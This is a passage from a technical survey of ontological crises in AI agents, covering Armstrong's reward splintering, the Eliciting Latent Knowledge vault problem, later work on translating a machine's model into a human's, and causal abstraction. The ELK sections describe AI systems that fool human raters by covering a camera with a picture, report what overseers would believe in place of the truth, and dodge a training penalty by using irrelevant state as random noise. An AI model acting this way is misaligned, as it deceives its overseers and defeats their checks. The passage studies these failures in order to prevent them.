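For models that disagree, Armstrong defines a length L(r), which is the smallest correction to the two sets of weights that would make r Q-preserving. To calculate it, we look for corrected weights Q_0′ and Q_1′ that satisfy the inequalities and minimise

Σ |Q_0(w_0) − Q_0′(w_0)| + Σ |Q_1(w_1) − Q_1′(w_1)|.

Suppose the old model has two worlds, each with weight 0.5. The new model splits the second in two and has weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first old world weighs 0.1 less than its successor, and the second weighs 0.1 more than its two successors combined. Correcting each mismatch requires changing the weights by at least 0.1, so L = 0.2. We could change the old weights to 0.6 and 0.4, or the new ones to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Either way, the changes total 0.2.

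Armstrong proves three properties of L:

1. L(r) is zero exactly when r is Q-preserving.
2. If r is Q-relational, we can leave the old weights alone and make the whole correction to the new ones.
3. If two successive relations are Q-birelational, the length of the combined relation is at most the sum of their lengths.

Armstrong also extends the theorem about underlying models to any Q-birelational relation. We choose a number α between 0 and 1 as the old model's share of the total correction. If α is 0, the old model counts as correct and the new one as an approximation, and if α is 1, the roles are reversed. An agent that has just abandoned its old model would presumably choose 1.

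Armstrong proposes L as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is. It combines how far the models differ in ordinary situations, how far they differ in unusual ones, and the probability each model assigns to the unusual ones. He accepts that a low L can mean either that the models make similar predictions or that they differ only in situations where both predict the agent will never be. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a September 2022 episode of a podcast on AI safety, he describes L as a measure of how well models correspond in typical environments.

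An agent that plans may not stay in typical environments. Suppose it pulls a certain lever on only one occasion in a thousand. In the old model, pulling the lever opens a gate with probability 0.9 and jams it with probability 0.1. In the new model, these probabilities are swapped. L is only 0.0016, out of a possible 2, because the worlds in which the agent pulls the lever have so little weight. But the total variation error for the act of pulling, which we used for state maps, is 0.8. If the agent wants the gate open and its old plan is to pull the lever every time from now on, L rises to 1.6, even though the probabilities in both models for what the lever does are unchanged.

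L also measures disagreement about facts, which is different from doubt about values. In the example where L is 0.2, each new world is linked to only one old world, so its utility is not in doubt. In the sealed box example, L is zero because the weights match perfectly, but the agent's preference between the balls could still be reversed.

L also doesn't measure how differently the two models describe the world, since it depends only on weights and links. For this, Armstrong tentatively suggests measuring how closely features depend on one another, by adding up the entropy of each feature (its uncertainty in bits) and subtracting the entropy of Q. The gas model scores 2 + 2 + 3.08 − 4, or 3.08 bits. If we add a second copy of temperature under another name, the score doubles to 6.16, although the model contains nothing new. Armstrong says there may be more direct measures.

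### Refactoring a reward

Armstrong begins his treatment of goals with a more familiar kind of map. A new model refines an old one if there is a map, q, from some of the new worlds that reaches every old world, and if the new model's weights are at least as good by whatever mixture of accuracy and simplicity we prefer. Like φ, q runs from new worlds to old ones, but it may leave some new worlds without an image.

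If R is a reward function on the old worlds, a refactoring of R is any reward function R* on the new worlds that equals R∘q, the carried-over utility, wherever q applies. On new worlds that match nothing in the old model, R* can take any value.

Armstrong borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky about a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow. The old model has only colour and texture, and its reward is the number of red objects. The new model adds shape and glow. As long as the factory contains only ordinary rubes and bleggs, counting red things, smooth things, cubes or dark things gives the same total. Any weighted sum of the four counts also gives that total if the weights add up to 1, even if some are negative.

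The mixtures differ on unusual objects. Armstrong's examples include a rube with fur and a red, dark, furred egg, which he shows halfway between a rube and a blegg.

| Refactoring | Rube | Blegg | Furred rube | Red, dark, furred egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of all four | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

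An agent with the last reward function would sort rubes perfectly and destroy red eggs. Armstrong includes this function to show how strange a reward function can be and still fit all the training examples.

A reward splinters when it has several natural refactorings in a new model and they disagree. Armstrong adds "natural" because otherwise every reward would splinter immediately, since we can always define a function that counts all red objects except one particular furred rube. A natural refactoring must be simple to state in the new features but need only match the old reward approximately. Armstrong doesn't define "simple" and "approximately" exactly, and suggests that splintering comes in degrees. New features don't always cause splintering. For example, if the agent learns to tell red from reddish purple, and all rubes are one or the other, the count of rubes stays the same.

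The gas example shows why it matters that the match is only approximate. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike. A better model, based on the van der Waals equation, adds a feature for the volume the molecules take up, so "a litre of gas" splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Suppose an agent has to keep a gas at 300 kelvin. Its old model calculated temperature as PV/nR, where n is the amount of gas and R here is the gas constant. In the new model, temperature and PV/nR are separate quantities, both simple to state. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 24 litres, PV/nR is about 299, so the agent can use either. If we compress the gas to half a litre at the same temperature, PV/nR falls to about 240, so an agent that aims for PV/nR = 300 will overheat it.

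The order in which an agent learns things can hide a splintering. Suppose an agent's model contains only colour, and all the red objects in its training examples were cubes. It moves to a place where colour and shape vary independently, and continues to count red things. When it later adds shape to its model, the obvious refactoring is still to count red things. But if it had gone straight from the training examples to the full model, it would have seen that the reward might have been for cubes. Armstrong therefore wants the agent to compare each new model with the one it was trained on. De Blanc's method of always translating from the original model also prevents an agent from settling an ambiguity by accident.

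A goal can become ambiguous even when the model doesn't change. A commenter on Armstrong's work gave the example of a program trained to tell black cats from white dogs that then sees a white cat. The program's features and probabilities stay the same. Armstrong places such cases on the same scale as changes of physics, with a car painted an unfamiliar colour near the easy end.

### What an agent could do about it

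Armstrong suggests a second measure that suits the problem of utility better than L does. It gives each candidate reward function a weight f, which is higher if the function is simple and matches the known rewards. It then compares what the agent could achieve if it knew which candidate was right with what it can achieve by maximising the weighted mixture:

Σ f(R) · max(R) − max(Σ f(R) · R),

where "max" means the highest expected reward that any plan can obtain. The result is never negative. For the sealed box, suppose the two candidates are "A is worth 1 and B nothing" and the reverse, with equal weights. An agent that can choose a ball gets 1 if it knows the right candidate and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the measure is 0.5, where L was zero. Because it depends on the best plan for each candidate, it also takes account of rare worlds that the agent could choose to bring about.

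Suppose an agent can make ten objects and doesn't know whether its reward counts red things or cubes. If it can make red cubes, one plan satisfies both candidates and the measure is zero. The reward has splintered, but the agent should do the same thing either way. If paint won't stick to cubes, it has to choose between red eggs and blue cubes. Knowing the right candidate would be worth 10 and maximising the mixture is worth 5, so the measure is the difference, 5.

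At that point the agent might ask a person. Armstrong regards this as a stopgap, because a sufficiently capable agent could predict what answer each question would get and so in effect choose its own reward. The agent could instead act conservatively, for example by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the two counts. It would then make five red eggs and five blue cubes, and do fairly well on either reading.

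All this assumes that the right candidate is on the list. In the AXRP episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that finding good candidates is a bigger challenge than choosing among them. He had begun testing this at his company, Aligned AI, with pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. Pictures of two zeros are labelled "zero" and pictures of two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve and stroke would work equally well for sorting these pictures. Which candidates are worth considering depends on the unlabelled pictures. The agent needs to separate top from bottom if some of them show a zero above a one, but it needs different features if some show half of one digit joined to half of another.

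### The blockchain objection

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, argued that natural refactorings are harder to pick out than this suggests. The Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, grows longer almost every day, so the world is always entering states that no training example covers. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance. This preference could be extended to say that they will always want one, or that they will want one until the blockchain reaches some future length and a low balance after that. All the evidence so far fits both extensions.

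Conservatism doesn't help, because the two candidates agree on nothing once the blockchain is long enough. If we average them with equal weights, the agent becomes indifferent to money, just as averaging the exact maps equally made an agent indifferent between red and green. Armstrong conceded that splintering happens constantly, and that cautious mixtures fail when the candidates are opposites. But he thought the odd candidates would mostly cancel. For every function that reverses at some length of the blockchain, there is another that doubles. If "unchanged", "reversed" and "doubled" have equal weights, the average is two-thirds of the original value, so the person still wants money.

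The cancellation depends on which odd candidates we include and how much weight each gets. Filan pressed Armstrong on this, and he compared it to the problem of induction, the question of why we should expect the future to resemble the past. Factual predictions need a prior that favours simple continuations, and Armstrong would use one here as well. It would draw on simplicity, on the fact that other human values don't suddenly reverse, and on people's meta-preferences, since hardly anyone wants their values to depend on the length of a blockchain. This is reasonable, but the prior contains judgements about human values that neither model supplies. Colthurst's proposal also needed judgements from outside the models.

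### Which relations should count?

The weaknesses Armstrong lists in his formalism include that features play little part in the morphisms, that improvements in the weights don't fit in well, and that changes of model are still not easy to understand. He also told AXRP that the formalism might be too general. It can express any change of model, but he said that "universality properties in maths are cheap and easy" and that he didn't know whether the formalism would be useful except as a tool for thinking.

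A category theorist who later examined the formalism was more optimistic about the mathematics but more critical of the definitions. The right class of morphisms might make it possible to prove that a given method of updating models is safe, or that it must fail under certain conditions. But the theorist argued that nobody has yet identified that class, and that none of Armstrong's listed conditions captures the changes we care about. The clearest example is ordinary learning, in which an agent learns that a feature has a certain value and drops every world where it has another. This is a restriction, so it fails every condition on the weights, and Armstrong can accommodate it only by reversing the relation.

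The critic also found that the two parts of a morphism don't match, because the weights come in degrees while a link is either present or absent. A relation cannot represent two worlds as compatible in principle but very unlikely to correspond, which helps explain why it fails to determine the flow. Some of the conditions also refer to the probabilities of individual worlds, which are all zero if a feature such as temperature varies continuously.

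As a repair, the critic suggests dropping the relation and using the flow itself as the morphism. A morphism would then be a joint probability distribution over old and new worlds whose row and column sums are Q_0 and Q_1. The critic warns that these sums may not be defined when a model assigns probabilities to only some sets of worlds, and presents the idea as a guide rather than a finished solution.

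For utilities, this would be close to de Blanc's method. If we divide each column of the joint distribution by the new world's weight, we get the shares of a stochastic φ. The requirement on the sums becomes the single equation φQ_1 = Q_0, whereas de Blanc's exactness condition has one equation for every action and another for the observations. Each joint distribution gives a definite utility to every new world with positive weight. But in the example of the red and green balls, there is still a range of joint distributions with the right sums, from one that makes the agent want ball A to one that makes it want ball B, and we would have to give the agent one of them.

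## Translating a machine's model into a human's, 2021 to 2026

In the cases so far, both models belonged to the same agent. When people train a machine to predict the world, the machine has the new model, while the old one, which their utilities refer to, is in their own heads. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, examines how to translate the machine's model into the human one. It cites de Blanc's paper among earlier work on similar problems.

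Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it, so a machine does. The machine's predictor takes the latest camera video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate some of the predicted videos, and a second program learns to imitate their ratings. The machine then takes the actions whose predicted video this program rates highest.

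A video that appears to show the diamond might show a fake, or a picture that a thief has put in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, a program that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

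Christiano and colleagues suppose that the person and the predictor both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the value of each variable determines the probabilities of others. The person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A reporter can search those points for the diamond and work out which of the person's three values applies. This is a state map from the new model to the old one. They admit that they can't say precisely what such maps should do in general, or why we should expect them to exist.

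### Two reporters that pass the same test

We can reduce the machine's model to four states. The diamond is in the vault or gone, and the camera shows a diamond or an empty pedestal. The person's model has only two states, "diamond" and "no diamond", with utilities of 1 and 0, and the person thinks the camera is right 99 times in 100. Here are two maps from the machine's states to the person's, under the names that Christiano and colleagues give them:

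| Machine's state | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera shows it | diamond | diamond |
| Diamond gone, camera shows an empty pedestal | no diamond | no diamond |
| Diamond gone, camera shows a diamond | no diamond | diamond |
| Diamond there, camera shows an empty pedestal | diamond | no diamond |

The direct translator reports what is true according to the machine's model, while the human simulator reports what the person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading.

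People can label the first two cases with confidence, and both reporters answer those correctly, so training on them gives no reason to prefer either reporter. If a trick fools the people who write the labels, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistake.

The difference matters once the machine plans. Suppose it can post guards, who keep the diamond safe with probability 0.9, or put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, which always looks right but leaves the real diamond only a 0.2 chance of surviving the night. With the direct translator, guards are worth 0.9 and the picture 0.2. With the human simulator, the picture is worth 1, so the machine chooses it and aims for a state that was absent from the training data.

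De Blanc's criteria would choose the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. Suppose that nothing changes in either model while the machine waits. Both maps then preserve the transitions, and only the observations can separate them. When the diamond is gone but the camera still shows one, the human simulator answers "diamond". Given that answer, the person's model assigns the camera's picture a probability of 0.99, so the error is 0.01. The direct translator answers "no diamond", for which the person's model assigns the same picture a probability of 0.01, so the error is 0.99. Matching the observations preserved the agent's goal in the corridor because the old model was right about the sensors, whereas here the person's model is wrong about the camera.

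More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. A commenter on the 2022 post *Implications of automated ontology identification* imagines two situations in which all the easy cases have the same labels but the right answer to some hard case differs. The owner of the diamond and a film-maker who only needs a picture of it could agree on every labelled video, but the human simulator would be the right map only for the film-maker. Because the labels don't distinguish the two situations, a classifier that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" to the hard case in both.

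### Harder training cases

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works even in the worst case. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to describe a possible predictor that would defeat it. Their first proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while someone watching checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the watcher therefore mislabels the video.

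However, a reporter could simulate a tireless watcher who checks all hundred flaws. It would get every label right but still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows. AI assistants might teach people that physics first, but this could take far more computation than training the predictor did. For example, training a program to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

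A third proposal, imitative generalization, searches for the changes to the person's model that would make its predictions as accurate as possible. The person adopts the changes, operates the vault and labels the results. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for diamonds, or may keep the variable but change its meaning. The person would then be in an ontological crisis, able to predict very accurately but unable to say whether the diamond is safe.

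Christiano and colleagues don't think translating a machine's model into a human's would be hopeless. If aliens gave us the program that runs our universe, we might recognise people and tables in it much sooner than we could have written the program ourselves. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising the right translation in any model, and they don't have one.

Another approach keeps the same training data but rewards some property that only a direct translator would have. A simulator uses only the video and the actions, so we might reward reporters whose answers vary with the rest of the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published after a contest for solutions, describes how a reporter could defeat this. It can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers for choosing among the things a person might believe. In the vault,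 it could answer "no diamond" in the one case in a hundred where some speck of dust is in a particular place. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state without revealing anything about the diamond.

### What makes a model good

Erik Jenner, who has discussed such translations with other contestants, began with the more basic question of what a good model of the world consists of. Suppose a robot has to catch a ball. It could track only whether it has caught the ball, but that wouldn't help it predict whether it will have caught it a second later. If it tracks the ball's position and velocity in three dimensions, it can predict how both will change and also tell when it has caught the ball.

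Jenner expresses this with a diagram. Let m be the map from states of the world to states of the robot's model. We can let the world move forward one step and then apply m, or apply m first and then let the model predict its own next state. The diagram commutes if both routes lead to the same model state. The model only has to predict the things it tracks, not the whole world. An empty model does this perfectly, so Jenner also requires the model to contain enough information to calculate how well the robot is doing.

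One of Jenner's examples involves drawing balls without replacement from an urn that starts with five red, five blue and five green. A model that tracks how many of each colour have been drawn can give the right probabilities for its own next state, but a model that tracks only the number of red balls drawn times the number of blue ones can't. If the product is 4, there may have been two of each, in which case the next red or blue ball will make it 6, or there may have been one red and four blue, in which case the next will make it 8 or 5. This is the lumpability condition again, except that Jenner has to find the model's transitions as well as the map, while de Blanc had both models from the start.

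The operation in the diagram can be arithmetic instead of the passage of time. Computers store a number by keeping its leading digits and its size. If we only added numbers, Jenner argues, we could do almost as well by keeping the 1,000th to 1,010th digits after the decimal point, because each digit of a sum depends mostly on the digits in the same place. But multiplication mixes digits from distant places, and only the leading digits of a product depend mainly on the leading digits of the factors. So the details worth keeping depend on what we need to calculate.

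Jenner wants to pick the smallest model that makes the diagram commute and can still express the goal. He calls one model finer than another if a further map leads from the first to the second. Many pairs of models can't be compared this way, such as a count of red balls and a count of blue balls, so there may be several smallest models. He leaves open when there is only one. Dean and Givan's coarsest partition already settles the question for finite models with exact diagrams and deterministic maps. John Wentworth prefers a stricter diagram in which the model must also predict distant parts of the world, an approach related to the later idea of natural latents.

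### Three conditions on a translation

Suppose a map h takes the world to the person's model, and a map m takes the world to the machine's model. A translation τ takes the machine's states to the person's. Jenner examines which parts of the combined diagram we could require to commute.

The simplest condition is τ∘m = h, which means translating the machine's state gives what the person already believes. In the vault, h depends only on what the camera shows, so this condition selects the human simulator. It also means the person can't learn anything new from the translation.

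We could instead leave out the world and require τ to preserve the transitions between the two models, as an exact map does. Scott Viteri, in *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, proposed a version of this condition in his contest entry. Like de Blanc, he wanted to give the machine the utility function U∘F, where U is the person's utility function and F is the translation. To learn F, he would minimise

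Dist(s_1, s_2) + w · |U(s_1) − U(s_2)|.

Here s_1 is the translation of the machine's next state, and s_2 is the state the person would reach if they started from the translation of the machine's current state and then received their own observation. Dist counts the steps between two states in the person's model, and w is a weight. The second term puts a heavier penalty on errors that affect utility than on errors that don't, which total variation distance does not do.

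Viteri noticed that the formula doesn't always determine F. If both models contain only the states "diamond" and "no diamond", the map that preserves them and the map that swaps them fit equally well. If each model just counts upwards by one, F can add any constant to the count, much as any rotation worked for the ring of four cells. He expected real models to have enough connections between states to prevent exact ties.

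In the vault example, the observations break the tie in favor of the wrong translation. A person who always believes the camera will be in the state "diamond" whenever the camera shows a diamond. The formula is zero only if F gives the same answer, so it again selects the human simulator. Viteri himself expected that where a trick would fool the person, F might learn a "white lie", a false belief from which the person would still predict correctly. Jenner objected more generally that the translation can describe an imaginary world that the person's model predicts easily, whether or not it resembles the real one.

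Readers of *REPL's and ELK*, a 2022 post in which Viteri presented the proposal publicly, objected that calculating s_2 requires a person who can absorb a complete description of a state and say what follows from it. Nobody can do this, so one reader thought we would have to train a network to imitate such a person. Viteri replied by describing an experiment he was running in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The "human" agent sees only the majority colour of each 5 × 5 square, and the "AI" agent sees only the majority colour of each 3 × 3 square. He planned to test whether the AI could use F to suggest beliefs that would improve the human's predictions.

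Viteri reassessed these ideas in 2023 in *Conversationism*. If F can output probability distributions, it can send every machine state to the uniform distribution over human states. When the person's transitions only permute the states, that distribution never changes, so F has no error. The carried-over utility is then the same for every machine state, and the machine has no reason to protect the diamond. Viteri considered penalising maps that send different states to similar outputs, but thought this ad hoc. In a reply, Jenner suggested requiring the translation to preserve some information we care about. For the vault, that would be the diamond's location, but if we could already find that in the machine's model, we would hardly need the translation.

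Viteri had also tried adding a second map back to the machine's model, as de Blanc did. If both maps are neural networks, they can hide information from the person. Suppose the machine's model has five states and the person's has two. The first network can encode the five states as probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for "diamond", and the second can recover the state from the exact number. De Blanc's tables can't do this, because they translate a mixture by averaging the translations of its parts. Viteri concluded that his diagrams didn't deal with human simulation, and came to see the problem as "basically unsolvable" for anyone trying to align a separate, superintelligent machine.

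Jenner's remaining condition is that the translation should help the person predict what will really happen, which he takes to be roughly what imitative generalization does. Suppose the diamond is gone, a picture covers the camera, and at each step the picture falls off with probability p. A person who trusts the camera and hears "no diamond" will expect to see an empty pedestal at the next step, and will be right with probability p. A person who hears "diamond" will expect to see the diamond, and will be right with probability 1 − p. Judged only by the next step, the condition therefore favours the direct translator when the picture is more likely than not to fall off. If a thief instead replaces the camera's signal permanently, p is zero and the condition favours the answer "diamond", even though the diamond is gone.

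If the person's model included pictures in front of cameras, the person could hear the truth and still predict the video correctly. Imitative generalization allows for this by changing the person's model, but the changed model may no longer contain diamonds. Jenner regarded the other possible diagrams as variations on these three and doubted that any simple extension would single out the direct translator.

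### Learning values from mistaken ratings

Human simulation can still be useful for interpreting what people say. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) that if we knew these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, we could conclude that they value grasping.

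The model of a person has a finite list of features, the things the person cares about. The person's ontology assigns every possible history of the world a number for each feature, which measures how strongly that feature is really present. The reward object, r, assigns a value to each feature. The value of a history is the sum of each feature's strength times its reward. When the person watches a video, their rating is the same kind of sum, but it uses the strengths the person believes the features have. So the method needs both a human simulator to interpret the ratings and a direct translator to work out the value of what really happened.

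In the vault, let the features be "diamond safe" and "camera blocked". Suppose the person rates three videos:

| Video | What happened | What the person believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, clear view | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Clumsy picture over the camera | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Perfect picture over the camera | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The first two ratings give r = (1, −1), so the third video shows a history worth −1, although the person rated it 1. If the person had never noticed that a picture was blocking the camera, we would have only the first and third ratings. These are consistent with any reward for blocking the camera, including a large positive one.

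Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. Let B be the matrix that turns rewards into ratings, L the matrix that turns rewards into the values of histories, and V the set of rewards we consider possible, which must be a linear space. If the ratings are known, the remaining ambiguity in the values is

L(ker B ∩ V),

where ker B contains every change to the rewards that leaves all the ratings the same. The ambiguity disappears exactly when every such change within V also leaves the value of every history the same. It is enough that each history's true features are a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of features that the person has believed in. If V contains all rewards, this is also necessary. The person can misunderstand many of the videos, as long as the others provide the missing information.

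Assumptions about rewards can replace some of the data. In one of their examples, we want to find out how much a child likes four features of stories: rule-breaking, unusual storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Ratings of four suitable stories determine all the rewards. If we know that children value scariness and moral lessons in exactly opposite amounts, three stories can be enough.

These results assume exact ratings and exact beliefs, and Lang and Forré leave the approximate case to future work. The errors in the inferred reward could be large. Suppose the clumsy picture barely arouses suspicion, and the person's beliefs are (0.99, 0.01). The right rating is 0.98, which again gives a reward of −1 for blocking the camera. If the person rounds the rating up to 1, the calculation gives +1 and the machine learns to block cameras, even though the condition for removing the ambiguity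 holds in both cases.

### A translation that only has to exist

Because nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, Lang and Forré ask when another model can stand in for the person's own. One model covers another if, for every possible reward in the second, some reward in the first gives the same ratings and the same values for all histories. If a covering model also leaves no ambiguity, any rewards in it that fit the ratings give every history its correct value.

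A linear map from the machine's features to the person's is enough for covering if it translates both what really happened and what the person believes. Giving each machine feature the reward of its translation then carries the person's utility function over to the machine's model. But here, if such a map exists and the ratings leave no ambiguity, we can fit rewards directly to the machine's features without finding the map.

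The second condition is harder to meet than it was in the person's own model, because a covering model has at least as much ambiguity. Suppose the machine treats clumsy pictures and perfect ones as separate features. A linear map can add them to recover "camera blocked", so the machine's model covers the person's. But the person never believes a perfect picture is present, so no rating depends on its reward, and the machine could assign it any value. We would have to specify that both kinds of picture have the same reward, which requires knowing that the person doesn't distinguish them.

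Lang and Forré give an example where such knowledge is reasonable. A hand moves around a 2 × 2 grid and can press a button, and the person sees the grid only from below. The person cares about pressing the button but not about which way round the scene is. A model that treats mirror images as different states covers the person's model, but it could give pressing a reward of 1 in one position and a penalty of 1 in the mirror-image position. The ratings can't rule this out because the two positions look the same from below. Requiring mirror images to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity.

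In practice, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a large neural network as the machine's features. Research on such networks has found many human concepts that a linear map can read from their activations. Their proposal, which they describe as preliminary, has three steps:

1. Show the network what the person saw, with an instruction to think about it like a typical human evaluator, and record its activations.
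2. Find weights that reproduce the person's ratings from those activations.
3. Show the network the full history without the instruction, and apply the same weights to its activations to calculate the value.

Lang and Forré consider imitating human beliefs in the first step the most speculative part. They also suggest using an earlier, less capable version of the network in place of the instruction. For early experiments, they recommend tasks in which the person lacks information that no amount of intelligence could recover from the video. The same network could then be used for both steps without an instruction.

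The instruction might change what the network writes without making a matching change in its activations. Lang and Forré cite research in which activations sometimes showed whether a statement was true even when the network's output was false. If the activations still distinguish a perfect picture from the real scene, the second step will connect the person's high rating with the picture, and the machine will learn to cover the camera.

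## Causal abstraction and maps that fit anything, 2017 to 2026

An exact state map preserves the results of each of the agent's own actions. Researchers who study causation also want a coarse model to correctly predict the effects of any change that anyone might make to the world. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of cholesterol. Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and tested this with diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it. The total is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets can raise it equally by raising different kinds.

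Suppose an agent with the old model wants total cholesterol to be low. If it learns about LDL and HDL, the obvious state map adds the two together. Under the carried-over utility function, the agent then gains as much from removing HDL, which is protective, as from removing LDL, which is harmful.

### Two radiators and one total

A causal model consists of variables, an equation for each, and some outside influences. An intervention fixes one or more variables at chosen values and ignores their equations.

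Suppose two radiators heat a room, with outputs x_1 and x_2 that can each be between 0 and 3 kilowatts. The second is next to a draughty window, so the temperature rises by y = 2x_1 + x_2. A thermostat normally sets the two outputs equal. A coarse model replaces them with their total, s = x_1 + x_2, and predicts y = 1.5s.

While the thermostat is in control, the coarse model is always right. But if someone sets the first radiator to 3 and turns the second off, the room warms by 6 degrees, and if they do the reverse, it warms by 3. The coarse model predicts 4.5 in both cases because the total is 3 in both, but the effect of that total depends on which radiator is on.

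In general, let the temperature be y = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the power of the two radiators. If people can set the radiators separately, the total power is a valid variable exactly when a_1 = a_2, because only then does the temperature depend only on the total. Otherwise, moving a kilowatt from one radiator to the other changes the temperature but not the total. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes a version for averages of many causes and effects, in which each cause's coefficients must add up to the same number across all the effects.

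Whether the condition holds depends on which interventions we allow. If a single dial sets both radiators to the same output, y = 1.5s is exact again.

Rubenstein and colleagues turn this into a definition. A function τ translates detailed states into coarse ones, and a second function ω translates interventions. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

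τ(detailed outcome of i) = coarse outcome of ω(i),

where the outcomes are probability distributions. Every coarse intervention must be the translation of some detailed one. If one intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must extend the other's translation or equal it. De Blanc's condition φT_1 = T_0φ has the same form, with the agent's actions as the only interventions and each action translated as itself.

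### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern show that unrelated models can meet this definition. Any two models are exact transformations of each other if no interventions are allowed and each model is certain to be in one particular state, because τ can send every state of one model to the actual state of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out another loophole, in which a map can rearrange values that have equal probability even if the rearrangement has no causal meaning, as with the red and green balls in the sealed box.

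Beckers and Halpern therefore propose a series of stricter definitions:

| Definition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | The match must be possible for every probability distribution over the detailed model's outside influences |
| τ-abstraction | τ must reach every coarse state, and τ alone determines ω |
| Strong τ-abstraction | Every intervention on the coarse variables must be allowed |
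| Constructive τ-abstraction | Each coarse variable must depend on its own separate group of detailed variables |

We determine ω from τ by looking at which states an intervention leaves possible. Setting both radiators to 2 makes 4 the only possible total, so it translates as "set s to 4". Setting only the first radiator to 3 leaves any total from 3 to 6 possible. No intervention on s leaves exactly that range, so this one has no translation.

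One of their examples fails to be a strong abstraction. The detailed model describes an object's mass, speed and height, and the coarse one its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass changes both energies. But any pair of energies is still possible once the mass is set, so the rule translates this intervention into no intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model works only if we exclude such interventions, for example by allowing only those that set mass, speed and height together.

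Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive.

In a τ-abstraction, as in Ravindran and Barto's homomorphisms, every coarse state must have at least one detailed state that maps to it. This is too strict for an agent whose old model contains a state, such as a haunted room, that no state in the new model corresponds to.

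### Measuring the error of a causal abstraction

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) say that scientific models are usually only approximate abstractions. They compare the same two routes, intervening and then translating or translating and then intervening, and define the error as the largest distance between the results across all allowed interventions and settings of the outside influences. They choose the translation of the outside influences that minimizes this error.

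For the radiators, the two routes differ by 0.5 × |x_1 − x_2| degrees, which is at most 1.5 degrees. Changing the coefficient from 1.5 to any other value would not reduce this maximum.

The worst case can be misleading if it almost never happens. Beckers and colleagues give the example of heating a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. So they also define a version of the error that averages over the ways people might carry out a coarse intervention. If whoever sets the total to 3 kilowatts divides it equally nine times in ten and otherwise uses only one radiator, the expected error is 0.15 degrees.

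Errors in the new model can matter even if its map to the old one is exact. Suppose the new model predicts the temperature of water to within 0.1 degrees, and the old model has only the states "ice" and "water". Near freezing point, that small error can change the translated state from one to the other. Beckers and colleagues prove that the translation can multiply the new model's error by a factor k, which depends on how distances between states in the new model relate to distances between states in the old one.

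They leave the choice of distance to the user, since one researcher may care about errors in a person's height and another may not. An agent could use the difference in utility as the distance, because the states being compared are old states, and the agent already has utilities for those. But this distance ignores any mistake that doesn't change the old utilities, so it gives the agent less evidence about which map is right.

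### Putnam's rock

So far, the difficulty has mostly been that no exact map exists. Philosophers of mind had already discussed the opposite difficulty, that too many maps exist. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system, such as a rock, realises every finite automaton. If having a mind only requires the right computation, this implies that rocks have minds.

Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's physical state changes slightly all the time, so at four successive moments it is in four different states, r_1 to r_4. We define "A" as "r_1 or r_3" and "B" as "r_2 or r_4". Under this map, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton.

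Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's map isn't enough because it covers only what actually happened. An automaton's rules also determine what it would do from states it never enters and with inputs it never receives, and a map must preserve these counterfactuals.

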